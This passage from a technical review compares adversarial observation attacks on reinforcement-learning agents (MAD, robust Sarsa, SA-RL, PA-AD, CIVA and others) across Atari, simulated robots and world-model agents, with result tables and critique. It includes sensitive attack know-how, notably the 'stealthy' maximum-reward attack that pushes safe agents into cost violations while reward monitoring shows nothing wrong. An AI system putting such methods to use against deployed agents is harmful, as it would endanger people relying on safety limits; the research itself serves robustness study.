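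D̃ doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses by taking the new action. Qu and colleagues justify it by Bellman's principle of optimality, arguing that departing from the best action at any point lowers the total reward. This argument holds only if the agent's usual action was the best one and the new action is strictly worse. A trained network sometimes makes mistakes, and forcing a different action may then help it. Two actions may also be equally good.

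The measure suits an attacker who can only query the agent. Qu and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees the action probabilities but not the network's weights, so they searched for perturbations with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. They attacked agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. On Breakout, changing a single pixel, about 0.01% of the input, significantly reduced the scores of all four agents. Attacking about 1% of the frames was enough to defeat the deep Q-network on the same game. These results show how few pixels and frames an attacker needs, but they don't compare D̃ with a Euclidean or KL objective.

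### Cross-entropy, best-action and worst-action attacks

Wang's 2022 experiments come closer to such a test, comparing three attack objectives on PPO agents playing Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival. The best-action attack lowers the probability of the agent's most likely action. The worst-action attack raises the probability of the action with the lowest value. Wang took this to be the agent's least likely action, based on a softmax relation between action values and probabilities. The third attack maximises cross-entropy with the clean policy, an objective that Wang proved optimal for a single step under the same relation.

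All three attacks used seven gradient steps and could change each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each average covers 2,500 episodes, from five trained agents with ten environment seeds per agent and 50 episodes per seed. The table gives scores for agents with ordinary training and for agents attacked during the last two thirds of training.

| Game and training | No attack | Random noise | Best action | Worst action | Cross-entropy |
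|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, ordinary | 99.4 | 98.7 | 11.2 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Space Invaders, ordinary | 2,836 | 2,846 | 133 | 68 | 63 |
| Carnival, ordinary | 4,387 | 4,389 | 766 | 524 | 542 |
| Boxing, under attack | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Space Invaders, under attack | 2,408 | 2,445 | 2,148 | 2,250 | 1,975 |
| Carnival, under attack | 3,918 | 3,919 | 3,839 | 3,798 | 3,743 |

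Wang tested two more training methods in the same way. The cross-entropy attack gave the lowest score in eight of the twelve combinations of game and training method, and the other two attacks gave the lowest in two each. The worst-action attack gave the lowest score on Boxing and Carnival against agents with ordinary training.

The budget against those agents is so large that the comparison is not very informative. On Space Invaders, the cross-entropy and worst-action attacks each reduced the score by about 98%. Both objectives are highest when the agent always takes the action that the clean policy favours least, so the two attacks should have similar effects when an attacker can get close to that point.

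The differences between the attacks are clearer on the hardened Space Invaders agents, whose scores fell by 18% under the cross-entropy attack, 11% under the best-action attack and 7% under the worst-action attack. The worst-action attack probably does the least damage because it uses its budget on an action that remains rare. In the Pong-like example, the agent moves up, stays still or moves down with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose an attacker can make only one of two small changes. Moving 0.01 of probability from up to down doubles the probability of the worst action but raises cross-entropy by only 0.045. Moving 0.10 from up to still raises cross-entropy by 0.23 but leaves the probability of the worst action unchanged. Under the softmax relation, the second change harms the agent five times as much, but the worst-action attacker picks the first.

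Wang's comparison included neither a critic-guided attack nor KL in either direction. The best-action loss is a simplified forward KL, and cross-entropy is reverse KL plus the perturbed policy's entropy, so the results may be weak evidence that reverse KL is the better attack objective on these games. But the entropy term could equally explain them.

Later work hasn't followed up on that hint. Duan and colleagues used symmetric distances for continuous control. Wang and colleagues still used forward KL as a baseline in 2026, alongside attacks that use a critic or learn from reward.

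### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No study appears to have compared KL, Euclidean distance, other f-divergences and minimum reward on the same agents, with the same budget and optimiser. Duan and colleagues' ablation has no minimum-reward attack, but it comes closest to comparing the first three, since the 2-Wasserstein distance equals the Euclidean distance between the mean torques when the covariance is fixed.

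*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) also uses more than one divergence, but to judge how easily someone could notice an attack. In three simulated sumo-wrestling tasks, it measures both the KL divergence and the Hellinger distance between the distributions of states that the agent visits with and without an attack. By both measures, attackers with a smaller budget caused a smaller shift, so the choice of divergence did not affect that conclusion.

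A full comparison would need agents for which f-divergences can rank attacks differently, such as Atari agents that sample their actions or soft actor-critic agents whose action variance depends on the observation. The experimenter would also have to run each objective from several random starts and record the KL that every attack reaches, so that a failed search isn't mistaken for a weak objective.

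## Experiments that set KL against critic-guided attacks

Several experiments have compared KL attacks with critic-guided attacks, though nobody has compared all the measures at once. On simulated robots, the critic-guided attack usually does more damage than the KL attack if its critic estimates action values well, and less if the critic is poor. For agents with safety limits, neither a large KL shift nor a low reward reliably indicates harm, and an attack that raises the agent's reward can be the most dangerous.

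### What each attack follows

All these attacks search for a false observation by following a gradient, so comparing the gradients shows how the attacks differ. Let J again be the matrix that converts a small change in the false observation into a change in the robot's mean torques, and let δ be the shift in those torques so far. If the policy's covariance Σ is fixed, the attacks move the observation in these directions:

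- MAD: JᵀΣ⁻¹δ
- an attack on Q: −Jᵀ∇ₐQ(s, a)
- an attack on V: −∇V(ŝ)

Here ∇ₐQ(s, a) is the direction of torque change that raises the action value fastest. MAD pushes the torques further in the direction they have already moved, after rescaling by their spread. The attack on Q pushes them in the direction that lowers their value in the true state.

The attack on V has no J in its formula, so it ignores how the policy will respond.

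PPO learns V but not Q, so when Zhang and colleagues ran a "critic attack" on PPO agents in 2020, they had to use V. To get a Q that doesn't depend on the agent's training, they designed the robust Sarsa (RS) attack. Sarsa is a standard learning algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. The attacker watches the finished agent at work, records these sequences, and trains a network to minimise

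Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first sum makes the estimates consistent over time: the value of an action should equal the reward it earns plus the discounted value of the next action. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises a Q that changes sharply between similar actions. Its maximum is over actions â close to a, for example within 0.05 in every coordinate when actions run from 0 to 1.

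The penalty matters because the recorded actions cluster around the policy's mean and hardly constrain Q elsewhere. Without the penalty, the network may have steep slopes there that are unrelated to reward, and the attack would follow them. Unlike MAD, RS needs the environment's rewards and a second round of training.

### Undefended robots

The table gives the average rewards over 50 episodes that Zhang and colleagues measured for one ordinary PPO agent per robot. Budgets are ℓ∞ limits on changes to the normalised sensor readings.

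| Robot (budget) | No attack | Random noise | Critic (V) | MAD | RS | RS and MAD combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

RS was stronger than MAD on all three robots, but by very different margins. On Humanoid, the difference of 104 is only about one standard error, so the two attacks may have been equally strong. On Walker2d, RS removed four fifths of the reward, while MAD removed 3%.

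Zhang and colleagues don't explain the contrast in the main text, but the Walker2d results suggest that MAD's torque errors may have been large enough to make the robot fall occasionally, but not reliably. Rewards under MAD had a standard deviation of 716, compared with 38 without an attack. If the robot walked normally in 48 of the 50 episodes and fell early in the other two, earning about 900 in each, the average would be 4,471 and the standard deviation about 730, both close to the reported figures. Under RS, the average was 914 with a standard deviation of only 54, so the robot probably fell early in nearly every episode.

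One possible reason is that KL is the same for opposite torque errors when the policy's covariance is fixed. If the policy also responds almost linearly within the budget, a perturbation and its opposite give MAD nearly the same KL, and the random noise at the start of each search determines which one it finds. The attack may then push the robot forward at one time step and backward at the next. Over 25 steps, pushes of equal size and random sign typically add up to 5 times a single push, while pushes in a constant direction add up to 25 times. RS follows ∇ₐQ, which distinguishes a push that makes the robot fall from one that steadies it.

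With a similar budget, MAD can cause much larger errors on Humanoid than on Walker2d. Humanoid has 376 sensor readings and Walker2d has 17, and an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every reading by the full amount. If each reading has an equal influence on a torque, an attacker who chooses the sign of every change well moves that torque √376, or about 19, times as far as typical random noise does. On Walker2d the factor is √17, or about 4. This would explain why random noise didn't lower Humanoid's reward while MAD cut it by nearly four fifths. Once the errors are that large, their direction may matter less, because almost any big error makes the robot fall.

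The number of sensors can't be the whole explanation, since MAD halved the reward on Hopper, which has fewer sensors than Walker2d. But Hopper's budget was 50% larger than Walker2d's, and a one-legged robot has less chance to recover from a bad step. Budget size probably matters on Walker2d too, since MAD did far more damage there in Qiaoben and colleagues' experiments, which used a budget of 0.15.

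MAD did better than the attack on V in all three cases, though the difference was only two standard errors on Hopper and not significant on Walker2d. The result was clearest on Humanoid, where the attack on V did no measurable harm. That attack looked for readings to which the critic assigned low values, whether or not they affected the torques. A successful MAD search at least guarantees that the perturbation changes what the robot does, and on Humanoid that was enough to do harm.

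Combining the KL objective with RS lowered the reward slightly further on Hopper and Humanoid but not on Walker2d. RS also lowered the reward more than MAD did against PPO agents trained to keep their KL shift small.

### KL and four other objectives on world-model agents

More recent experiments compare attacks on agents that see camera images and learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how the environment will change. Agents in the Dreamer family compress each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that also holds information from earlier frames. The actor network uses the latent state to choose an action, and the critic uses it to estimate value. During training, the agent practises on futures that the world model predicts.

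Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, compared five attack objectives on four agents of this family: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. The agents performed 20 simulated tasks, half of them robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and half from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing. The attacker could do one of the following:

- maximise forward KL between the clean and perturbed action distributions, as MAD does
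- maximise the entropy of the perturbed action distribution
- minimise the critic's value estimate
- maximise the squared distance between the clean and perturbed latent states
- maximise the KL divergence between the latent state inferred from the image and the one that the world model predicted

The last objective also uses KL, but to compare the agent's beliefs about its surroundings instead of its actions.

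Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested each objective with one and ten gradient steps at several ℓ∞ budgets, with 20 runs per setting. Their score is the average performance across the budgets as a share of the maximum possible, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The table gives the scores for two of the agents.

| Agent and tasks | Random noise | Action KL | Entropy | Value | Latent distance | Latent KL |
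|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.468 | 0.497 | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | 0.930 | 0.519 | 0.436 | 0.427 | 0.571 | 0.656 |
| R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | 0.819 | 0.351 | 0.381 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.421 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite | 0.763 | 0.319 | 0.304 | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.382 |

Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, the value attack was strongest in 32, the entropy attack in 28 and the action-KL attack in 12. The two attacks on the latent state were each strongest in 4. These counts understate the KL attack's strength because they don't reflect the size of each win. On the Control Suite, the KL and value attacks had almost the same average score. The KL attack fell behind mainly on the robot-arm tasks, by about 0.09 for both agents.

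The entropy attack beat KL on the robot-arm tasks without using a critic, so knowledge of value can't be the only advantage an attack can have over KL. For a Gaussian policy, entropy depends only on the spread of the actions, so this attack makes the arm's movements more random. Forward KL tends to favour less randomness, as the formula for a single torque showed. If the arm samples its actions, extra randomness probably hurts its ability to reach a precise point more than extra consistency does.

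A flaw in the search could also have weakened the KL attack. The published procedure starts each search at the clean image, where the gradient of KL is normally zero, so a single step would have had no direction to follow. The scores rule out a complete failure of this kind. If the single-step KL attack on R2-Dreamer had done no better than random noise on the Control Suite, it would have scored about 0.82. The ten-step attack would then have needed a negative score to bring the average down to 0.351, which is impossible. Dreamer agents draw part of their latent state at random, which may have moved the search off its starting point.

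The value attack lowers V(ŝ), an approach that failed on PPO agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that it works here because Dreamer agents use value estimates to evaluate imagined futures. But they attacked only agents that had finished training, whose actors choose actions directly from the latent state without using the critic. The attack more likely works because the actor and critic share the same latent state. A perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate also changes the actor's input, and the agent's memory can carry the error into later frames.

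Attacks on only some of the frames gave results consistent with a role for memory. On four Control Suite tasks with budgets up to 0.12, R2-Dreamer scored 0.487 under the KL attack and 0.442 under the value attack when they altered every frame. When they altered only every fourth frame, it scored 0.933 and 0.890, compared with 0.954 under random noise. The KL attack was then only slightly more damaging than noise, while the value attack kept more of its advantage. Attacks also did more damage in the first half of an episode than in the second.

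Zhang, Tan and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to the others on a simple reaching task, with budgets up to 0.16. The value and entropy attacks transferred best and the latent-KL attack worst. This might give an attacker who can't read the victim's network more reason to choose a value or entropy attack over one based on a divergence, but a single task is weak evidence.

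### Critic-derived directions

CIVA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, also lowers the critic's value estimate, but it restricts the search to a few directions. Images of 64 by 64 pixels with three colours contain 12,288 numbers, and a search over all of them can produce a different pattern in every frame. CIVA works in three stages:

1. Let the agent run for 200 steps, then compute a perturbation for each of 600 frames by taking eight gradient steps that lower the critic's estimate.
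2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the 32 directions that best describe those perturbations.
3. During the attack, search only among combinations of the 32 directions, again with eight steps per frame, and blend each result with the previous frame's.

Wang and colleagues found that 32 directions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the perturbations on every task. Replacing them with 32 random directions weakened the attack. It reduced the simulated walker's reward by 6.9%, compared with 26.1% for CIVA, and produced a KL shift of 0.058, compared with 1.130.

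CIVA's advantage over MAD therefore comes partly from its restricted search. A fairer test of the objective uses the variant that searches all the pixels with the critic, as MAD does with KL. The table compares this variant with MAD on the walker, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 24/255. It also includes the Bhattacharyya attack of Duan and colleagues, which uses no critic.

| Attack | Objective | KL shift | Reward drop |
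|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | forward KL | 0.753 | 1.8% |
| Duan and colleagues' attack | Bhattacharyya distance | 0.775 | 18.8% |
| CIVA without restricted directions | critic's value estimate | 0.730 | 12.6% |

MAD and the critic-guided variant shifted the action probabilities by almost the same amount, but the critic-guided variant reduced the agent's reward by seven times as much. The Bhattacharyya attack shifted the probabilities about as far and reduced reward even more without any information about value, which weakens the evidence that the critic found a more harmful direction. The comparison used five episodes per attack and reported no margins of error, so chance or details of the code could explain much of the gap between MAD and the critic-guided variant.

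The results for UAP-RL, which applies a fixed pattern, give some support to the idea that opposite pushes cancel out. Wang and colleagues describe its training objective as a measure of policy deviation such as KL, yet it lowered the walker's reward far more than MAD, whose perturbation changes by about 9 grey levels per pixel from one frame to the next. But UAP-RL also produced a larger KL shift than MAD, so steadiness may not fully explain the difference. Steadiness isn't always an advantage either, since CIVA did slightly more damage to the walker without its blending step.

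Wang and colleagues also attacked agents playing Pong and Crafter, a survival game that rewards the player for each new achievement. Illusory attacks are designed to lower action value while keeping the image close to what the agent expects to see.

| Attack | Pong: KL shift | Pong: score | Crafter: KL shift | Crafter: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | – | 10.1 |
| MAD | 0.155 | 7 | 1.837 | 8.1 |
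| UAP-RL | 0.098 | 18 | 0.310 | 7.1 |
| PA-AD | 0.069 | 17 | 0.913 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | 0.138 | 16 | 1.562 | 8.1 |
| Duan and colleagues' attack | 0.080 | 19 | 1.960 | 9.1 |
| CIVA | 0.184 | 3 | 0.326 | 7.1 |

Attacks with larger KL shifts tended to do more damage on Pong and less on Crafter. On Pong, the three attacks with the largest KL shifts also did the most damage, in the same order. On Crafter, the attack with the largest KL shift did the least damage, and the two with the smallest shifts did the most. The rank correlation between KL shift and lost reward (1 if the two orderings match, −1 if they are reversed) is about 0.83 on Pong, 0.37 on the walker and −0.93 on Crafter.

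A Pong agent can't change its behaviour much without losing points, at least when the ball is close to the paddle. In Crafter, an agent can collect wood and look for water in either order and still earn both achievements, so a large change in its action probabilities may only reorder what it does. Wang and colleagues' own explanation for the result is that the large shifts were mostly unrelated to long-term value.

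Wang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over five episodes, but all the Pong scores are whole numbers. An average of five whole numbers is whole only about one time in five, so this is very unlikely to happen by chance for all six attacks. The Crafter scores also differ by whole numbers. Each score may come from a single episode, or from five nearly identical ones, in which case a difference of one achievement is very weak evidence.

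### When low reward is not the harm

A delivery robot that stops moving earns no reward but endangers nobody, so reward alone doesn't measure safety. *Safe reinforcement learning* gives the agent a second signal, the *cost*, which counts safety violations such as collisions. The agent has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. An attack that lowers the reward may not cause the most serious failures, which are safety violations.

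Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that an attacker can make an agent break its safety limit by raising its reward. A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy within the limit earns more than the best one. So if an attack on the best permitted policy increases its reward, the attacked agent exceeds the limit.

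Suppose a car chooses between a fast road past a school, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a slow road with a reward of 6 and no cost. If the average cost may not exceed 0.2, the best policy takes the fast road with probability 0.2. An attacker can raise or lower this probability by up to 0.15.

| Attack | Probability of fast road | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 6.8 | 0.20 |
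| Maximise forward or reverse KL | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.05 |
| Minimise reward | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.05 |
| Maximise reward or cost | 0.35 | 7.4 | 0.35 |

Lowering the probability to 0.05 gives a forward KL of 0.140, compared with 0.054 for raising it to 0.35. The attacker who maximises KL therefore makes the car safer, and so does the attacker who minimises reward. The attacker who maximises reward pushes the cost to 0.35, well over the limit. An operator who monitors only the reward would see an unusually high reward. Liu and colleagues call an attack *stealthy* if it doesn't lower the reward.

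In practice, their attacks use critics. The maximum-reward attack searches for the permitted observation ŝ that maximises Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q_r(s, a), where Q_r is the action value for reward. This is the one-step minimum-reward attack with its sign reversed. The maximum-cost attack does the same with Q_c, the expected future cost of each action. Liu and colleagues report that attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning don't always work against safe agents, while the maximum-reward attack is very effective at inducing violations.

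The guarantee for the maximum-reward attack depends on the victim being the highest-reward policy within its cost limit. Such a policy tends to use its whole cost allowance, as the car does, so a small perturbation can push it over the limit. A trained agent may be more cautious than necessary, and the attack can then increase its reward without making it exceed the limit.

A small divergence still protects a safe agent, since the argument that limits the loss of reward also limits the rise in cost. Liu and colleagues assume that total variation between the clean and perturbed policies is at most L times the input change. If the attacker alters a single observation by at most ε, the expected cost then rises by no more than

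2Lε C_m [ p_s + γ/(1−γ) ]

where C_m is the largest cost in one step and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. They conclude that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, so that p_s is small. The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support when the discount factor is 0.99. The term γ/(1−γ) is then 99, while p_s is at most 1, so reducing p_s from 1 to 0 lowers the bound by only 1%.

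### Teams of agents with safety limits

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests these attacks on teams of agents. In one task, six agents jointly control a simulated robot hand that turns an object. The attacker can alter the observations of up to three agents, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06. The study describes its MAD attack as maximising the deviation between clean and perturbed actions, which sounds more like a Euclidean distance than KL.

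The table gives the total cost per episode, then the reward, with three agents under attack. Each row is a team trained with one of four safe-learning algorithms.

| Team | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 / 526 | 128.8 / 497 | 97.6 / 507 | 122.6 / 528 | 117.9 / 551 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 / 619 | 0.0 / 597 | 0.0 / 615 | 18.6 / 624 | 9.4 / 641 |
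| WCMASAC | 7.2 / 633 | 8.1 / 610 | 16.2 / 626 | 20.8 / 630 | 15.8 / 652 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 / 543 | 46.9 / 502 | 39.7 / 532 | 42.2 / 547 | 46.7 / 574 |

The maximum-reward attack raised both reward and cost for all four teams. MAD raised the cost less than the maximum-cost attack in every row, and less than random noise on two of the teams. On MACPO, MAD was weaker than noise whether one, two or three agents were under attack, but the standard deviations for MACPO are around 40, so the ranking of the attacks on that team is uncertain.

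The contrast is clearest for MAPPO-Lag, whose agents never broke a rule without an attack, under random noise or under MAD, but did under both critic-guided attacks. A higher reward doesn't always mean a violation, though. When only one MAPPO-Lag agent was attacked, the maximum-reward attack raised the reward from 619 to 636 and the cost stayed at zero. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem, because a team with zero cost was probably well inside its limit.

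The study's own attack, MinMax, first uses a critic to choose harmful target actions for the agents under attack, assuming that their teammates will respond in the way that best limits the damage. It then searches for false observations that bring the agents' actions as close as possible to those targets in Euclidean distance. Like the deceptive-policy attack of Qiaoben and colleagues, MinMax steers the agents towards harmful behaviour. With the cost critic and three agents under attack, it raised MAPPO-Lag's cost to 21.4, about 15% higher than under the maximum-cost attack.

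The second task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a budget of 0.08. The version of MinMax that maximises reward caused the highest cost on all four teams. The ordinary maximum-reward attack also raised the cost sharply as the attacker gained control of more agents' observations. MAD caused less cost and often made the reward collapse. By the usual minimum-reward measure, MAD would therefore count as the stronger attack, even though the attacks that preserved the reward made the robot break its safety rules more.

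## Experiments with adversaries trained to minimise reward

MAD and the critic-guided attacks choose each false observation separately. A trained adversary uses reinforcement learning over many episodes to find false observations that lower the agent's total reward. In two published sets of experiments on ordinary simulated robots, trained adversaries lowered reward more than MAD did every time. But training one takes millions of steps in the agent's environment and often fails, and a failed adversary can make a fragile agent look robust.

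### The attacker's decision process

Once the agent has finished training, finding its strongest adversary is a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the false observations it gives the agent, and it earns −r whenever the agent earns r.

From the adversary's point of view, the agent is just part of the environment. The probability of reaching s′ after showing ŝ is

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

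The adversary can learn from the states and rewards alone, without the agent's weights or gradients.

In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) say the main difficulty is that the adversary has a huge number of possible actions, because each action is an entire observation. They trained their adversaries with DDPG, which outputs one continuous action instead of a probability for every possible action. A final layer in the adversary's network shrinks any perturbation whose size, measured by Euclidean distance, exceeds the budget.

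If the agent is deterministic, the effect of a false observation depends only on the action that it triggers. The adversary's action value is then

Q_adv(s, ŝ) = −Q_ν(s, π(ŝ))

where Q_ν is the agent's action value while the adversary ν keeps attacking. The adversary can therefore learn values for torques or joystick moves instead of whole observations. If it can also differentiate the policy, it adjusts each false observation in the direction −Jᵀ∇ₐQ_ν. The one-step attack on Q follows the same formula but uses the clean action value.

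### Early results on small control tasks

Russo and Proutiere compared their adversaries with a critic-guided gradient attack that makes the agent more likely to take the action with the lowest value. The table gives the average reward lost with a budget of 0.05. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, and in Cartpole, a moving cart has to balance a pole.

| Task | Agent | Gradient attack | Trained adversary |
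|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Cartpole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander | DDPG | none (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

The trained adversary, which plans ahead, was stronger on every task than an attack using a one-step critic, and it also worked on agents it hadn't trained against. On Cartpole, the average loss across all the DQN agents was 16.8%. The experiments didn't test MAD or any other KL attack, so they don't show whether planning ahead is better than a KL attack.

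For Pong, Russo and Proutiere simplified the problem by hand. They described each frame by four numbers that locate the ball and the two paddles, and let the adversary move one object by one pixel. After about 500 training episodes, the agent's score had fallen from the maximum to nearly the minimum. This simplification requires knowing which features of the image matter.

They also found that knowing the policy speeds up the adversary's training. On MountainCar, where the lowest possible score is −200, an adversary that explored at random reduced the average score from −103 to −163, while one that sometimes explored towards the agent's least likely action reduced it to −174.

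Their paper also contains a bound on the loss of value:

loss ≤ 2 TV_max (R + γV_max) / (1−γ)

TV_max is the largest total variation that the attacker can cause in any state, R is the largest absolute reward, and V_max is the largest absolute value of any state when there is no attack. V_max is at most R/(1−γ). Substituting this limit into Russo and Proutiere's bound gives 2R TV_max/(1−γ)², which has the same constant as the corrected 2020 theorem behind MAD. When V_max is small, Russo and Proutiere's bound is tighter, by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ).

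### A learned adversary for simulated robots

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train adversaries against larger simulated robots. The adversary is a small network that outputs a perturbation, which the attack then clips to an ℓ∞ budget. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues call it "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network may not reach the optimum that the theory guarantees.

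They also show that an agent can be vulnerable even if its network makes no errors. In a small grid world, the agent looks up its moves in a table and reaches its goal every time. An adversary that can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. An agent that remembers its past observations and actions can avoid almost all of this harm.

### PA-AD

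SA-RL has to choose a value for every coordinate of the observation. Hopper has only 11 sensor readings, but an Atari agent typically sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which contain 28,224 numbers. The same agent chooses among at most 18 actions. PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, takes advantage of this difference by splitting the work between two components:

- The *director* learns by reinforcement learning. It sees the true state and proposes a direction in which to move the agent's action probabilities, with one number per action and a total of zero.
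- The *actor* doesn't learn. It follows the policy's gradient to find a permitted observation that moves the probabilities as far as possible in the proposed direction.

In the Pong-like example, the director could propose (−1, 0, +1) for up, still and down, which means moving probability from up to down. Perturbation B corresponds to this direction, and perturbation A to (−1, +1, 0). The director learns from the agent's rewards which direction is more harmful in each state. It only has to choose one number per action, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

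If the agent always plays its most probable action, the director names a target action instead. The actor then looks for an observation that raises the target's probability as far as possible above that of every other action. For robots, the director proposes a set of target torques â, and the actor minimises

KL( π(·|ŝ) ‖ N(â, σ²I) )

where N(â, σ²I) is a Gaussian centred on the target torques with the same spread σ in every direction. PA-AD therefore uses KL to steer the robot towards a target. If the agent's own covariance is fixed, minimising this KL is the same as minimising the Euclidean distance between the robot's mean torques and â, whatever the value of σ. Unlike MAD on PPO agents, the search doesn't give extra weight to torques with a small spread.

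### Rewards under each attack on simulated robots

The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents. Robust Sarsa (RS) is the critic-guided attack that learns its own estimate of Q. The PA-AD results come from Sun and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report the same figures as Zhang and colleagues for the older attacks, so their table isn't an independent replication.

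| Attack | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 ± 542 | 4,472 ± 635 | 7,117 ± 98 | 5,687 ± 758 |
| Random noise | 2,101 ± 793 | 3,007 ± 1,200 | 5,486 ± 1,378 | 5,261 ± 1,005 |
| MAD | 1,410 ± 655 | 2,869 ± 1,271 | 1,836 ± 866 | 1,759 ± 828 |
| RS | 794 ± 238 | 1,336 ± 654 | 489 ± 758 | 268 ± 227 |
| SA-RL | 636 ± 9 | 1,086 ± 516 | −660 ± 218 | −872 ± 436 |
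| PA-AD | 160 ± 136 | 804 ± 130 | −356 ± 307 | −2,580 ± 872 |

MAD caused between 44% and 68% of the drop in reward that the strongest attack caused on each robot. The share was highest on HalfCheetah and lowest on Walker2d, where MAD did hardly more damage than random noise.

The negative rewards on HalfCheetah and Ant came from robots travelling backwards. Zhang and colleagues observed that SA-RL caused this, while RS made the robots stop moving, which still earned a small positive reward.

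Tuning also favoured the trained adversaries. The RS result is the lowest from 30 settings, PA-AD's is the lowest from 50 trained adversaries, and SA-RL's is the lowest from 100 to 200. MAD has no training settings to tune. Picking the lowest of many noisy averages exaggerates an attack's strength slightly, but far too little to explain a gap of more than 4,000 points on Ant.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran the same attacks with the same budgets on agents with different baseline rewards.

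| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 ± 638 | 4,662 ± 22 | 5,048 ± 526 | 5,381 ± 1,308 |
| MAD | 1,763 ± 619 | 4,507 ± 675 | 918 ± 541 | 1,768 ± 929 |
| RS | 756 ± 36 | 1,062 ± 150 | 1,049 ± 50 | 1,097 ± 633 |
| SA-RL | 79 ± 2 | 719 ± 1,079 | −213 ± 103 | −1,398 ± 318 |
| PA-AD | 823 ± 182 | 336 ± 252 | −69 ± 22 | −3,107 ± 1,071 |

A trained adversary was again the strongest attack on every robot. SA-RL was strongest on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD was strongest on Walker2d and Ant. The strongest attack differs between the two tables only for Hopper, where PA-AD was even slightly weaker than RS in the 2025 results.

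MAD's results varied much more on Walker2d. With the same budget, it reduced the reward by 3% in both the 2020 and 2025 experiments but by 36% in 2021. Random noise reduced the reward by 33% in 2021 and by 3% or less in the other two experiments, so the 2021 agent was probably already fragile. Results from a single agent are therefore poor evidence of how strong MAD is on a task.

Li and colleagues also attacked agents that had trained against a strong adversary. Without an attack, these agents earned much less, and the differences between attacks were smaller. On Ant, for example, the average reward was 1,839 under MAD, 1,661 under RS, 1,648 under SA-RL and 1,675 under PA-AD, with standard deviations of 350 or more. PA-AD wasn't the strongest attack on any of these four agents, and RS was the strongest on Hopper.

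The ranking also depends on what the agent observes. When Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a walker that receives camera images, the critic-guided CIVA did more damage than PA-AD.

### Rewards under each attack on Atari games

Sun and colleagues also tested 13 combinations of game and agent on Atari, averaging over 1,000 episodes. The table shows six of these combinations. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The best-action attack lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. A2C is a training algorithm that produces a stochastic policy.

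| Agent, game (budget) | None | Best action | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing (0.001) | 96 ± 4 | 53 ± 16 | 95 ± 5 | 94 ± 6 | 19 ± 11 |
| DQN, Pong (0.0002) | 21 ± 0 | −10 ± 4 | 15 ± 4 | 20 ± 1 | −21 ± 0 |
| DQN, Freeway (0.0003) | 34 ± 1 | 12 ± 1 | 22 ± 3 | 34 ± 1 | 9 ± 1 |
| DQN, Alien (0.00075) | 1,623 ± 252 | 819 ± 486 | 869 ± 279 | 1,693 ± 439 | 256 ± 210 |
| A2C, Breakout (0.0005) | 356 ± 79 | 86 ± 104 | 304 ± 111 | 353 ± 79 | 44 ± 62 |
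| A2C, Seaquest (0.005) | 1,752 ± 70 | 356 ± 153 | 46 ± 52 | 1,752 ± 71 | 4 ± 13 |

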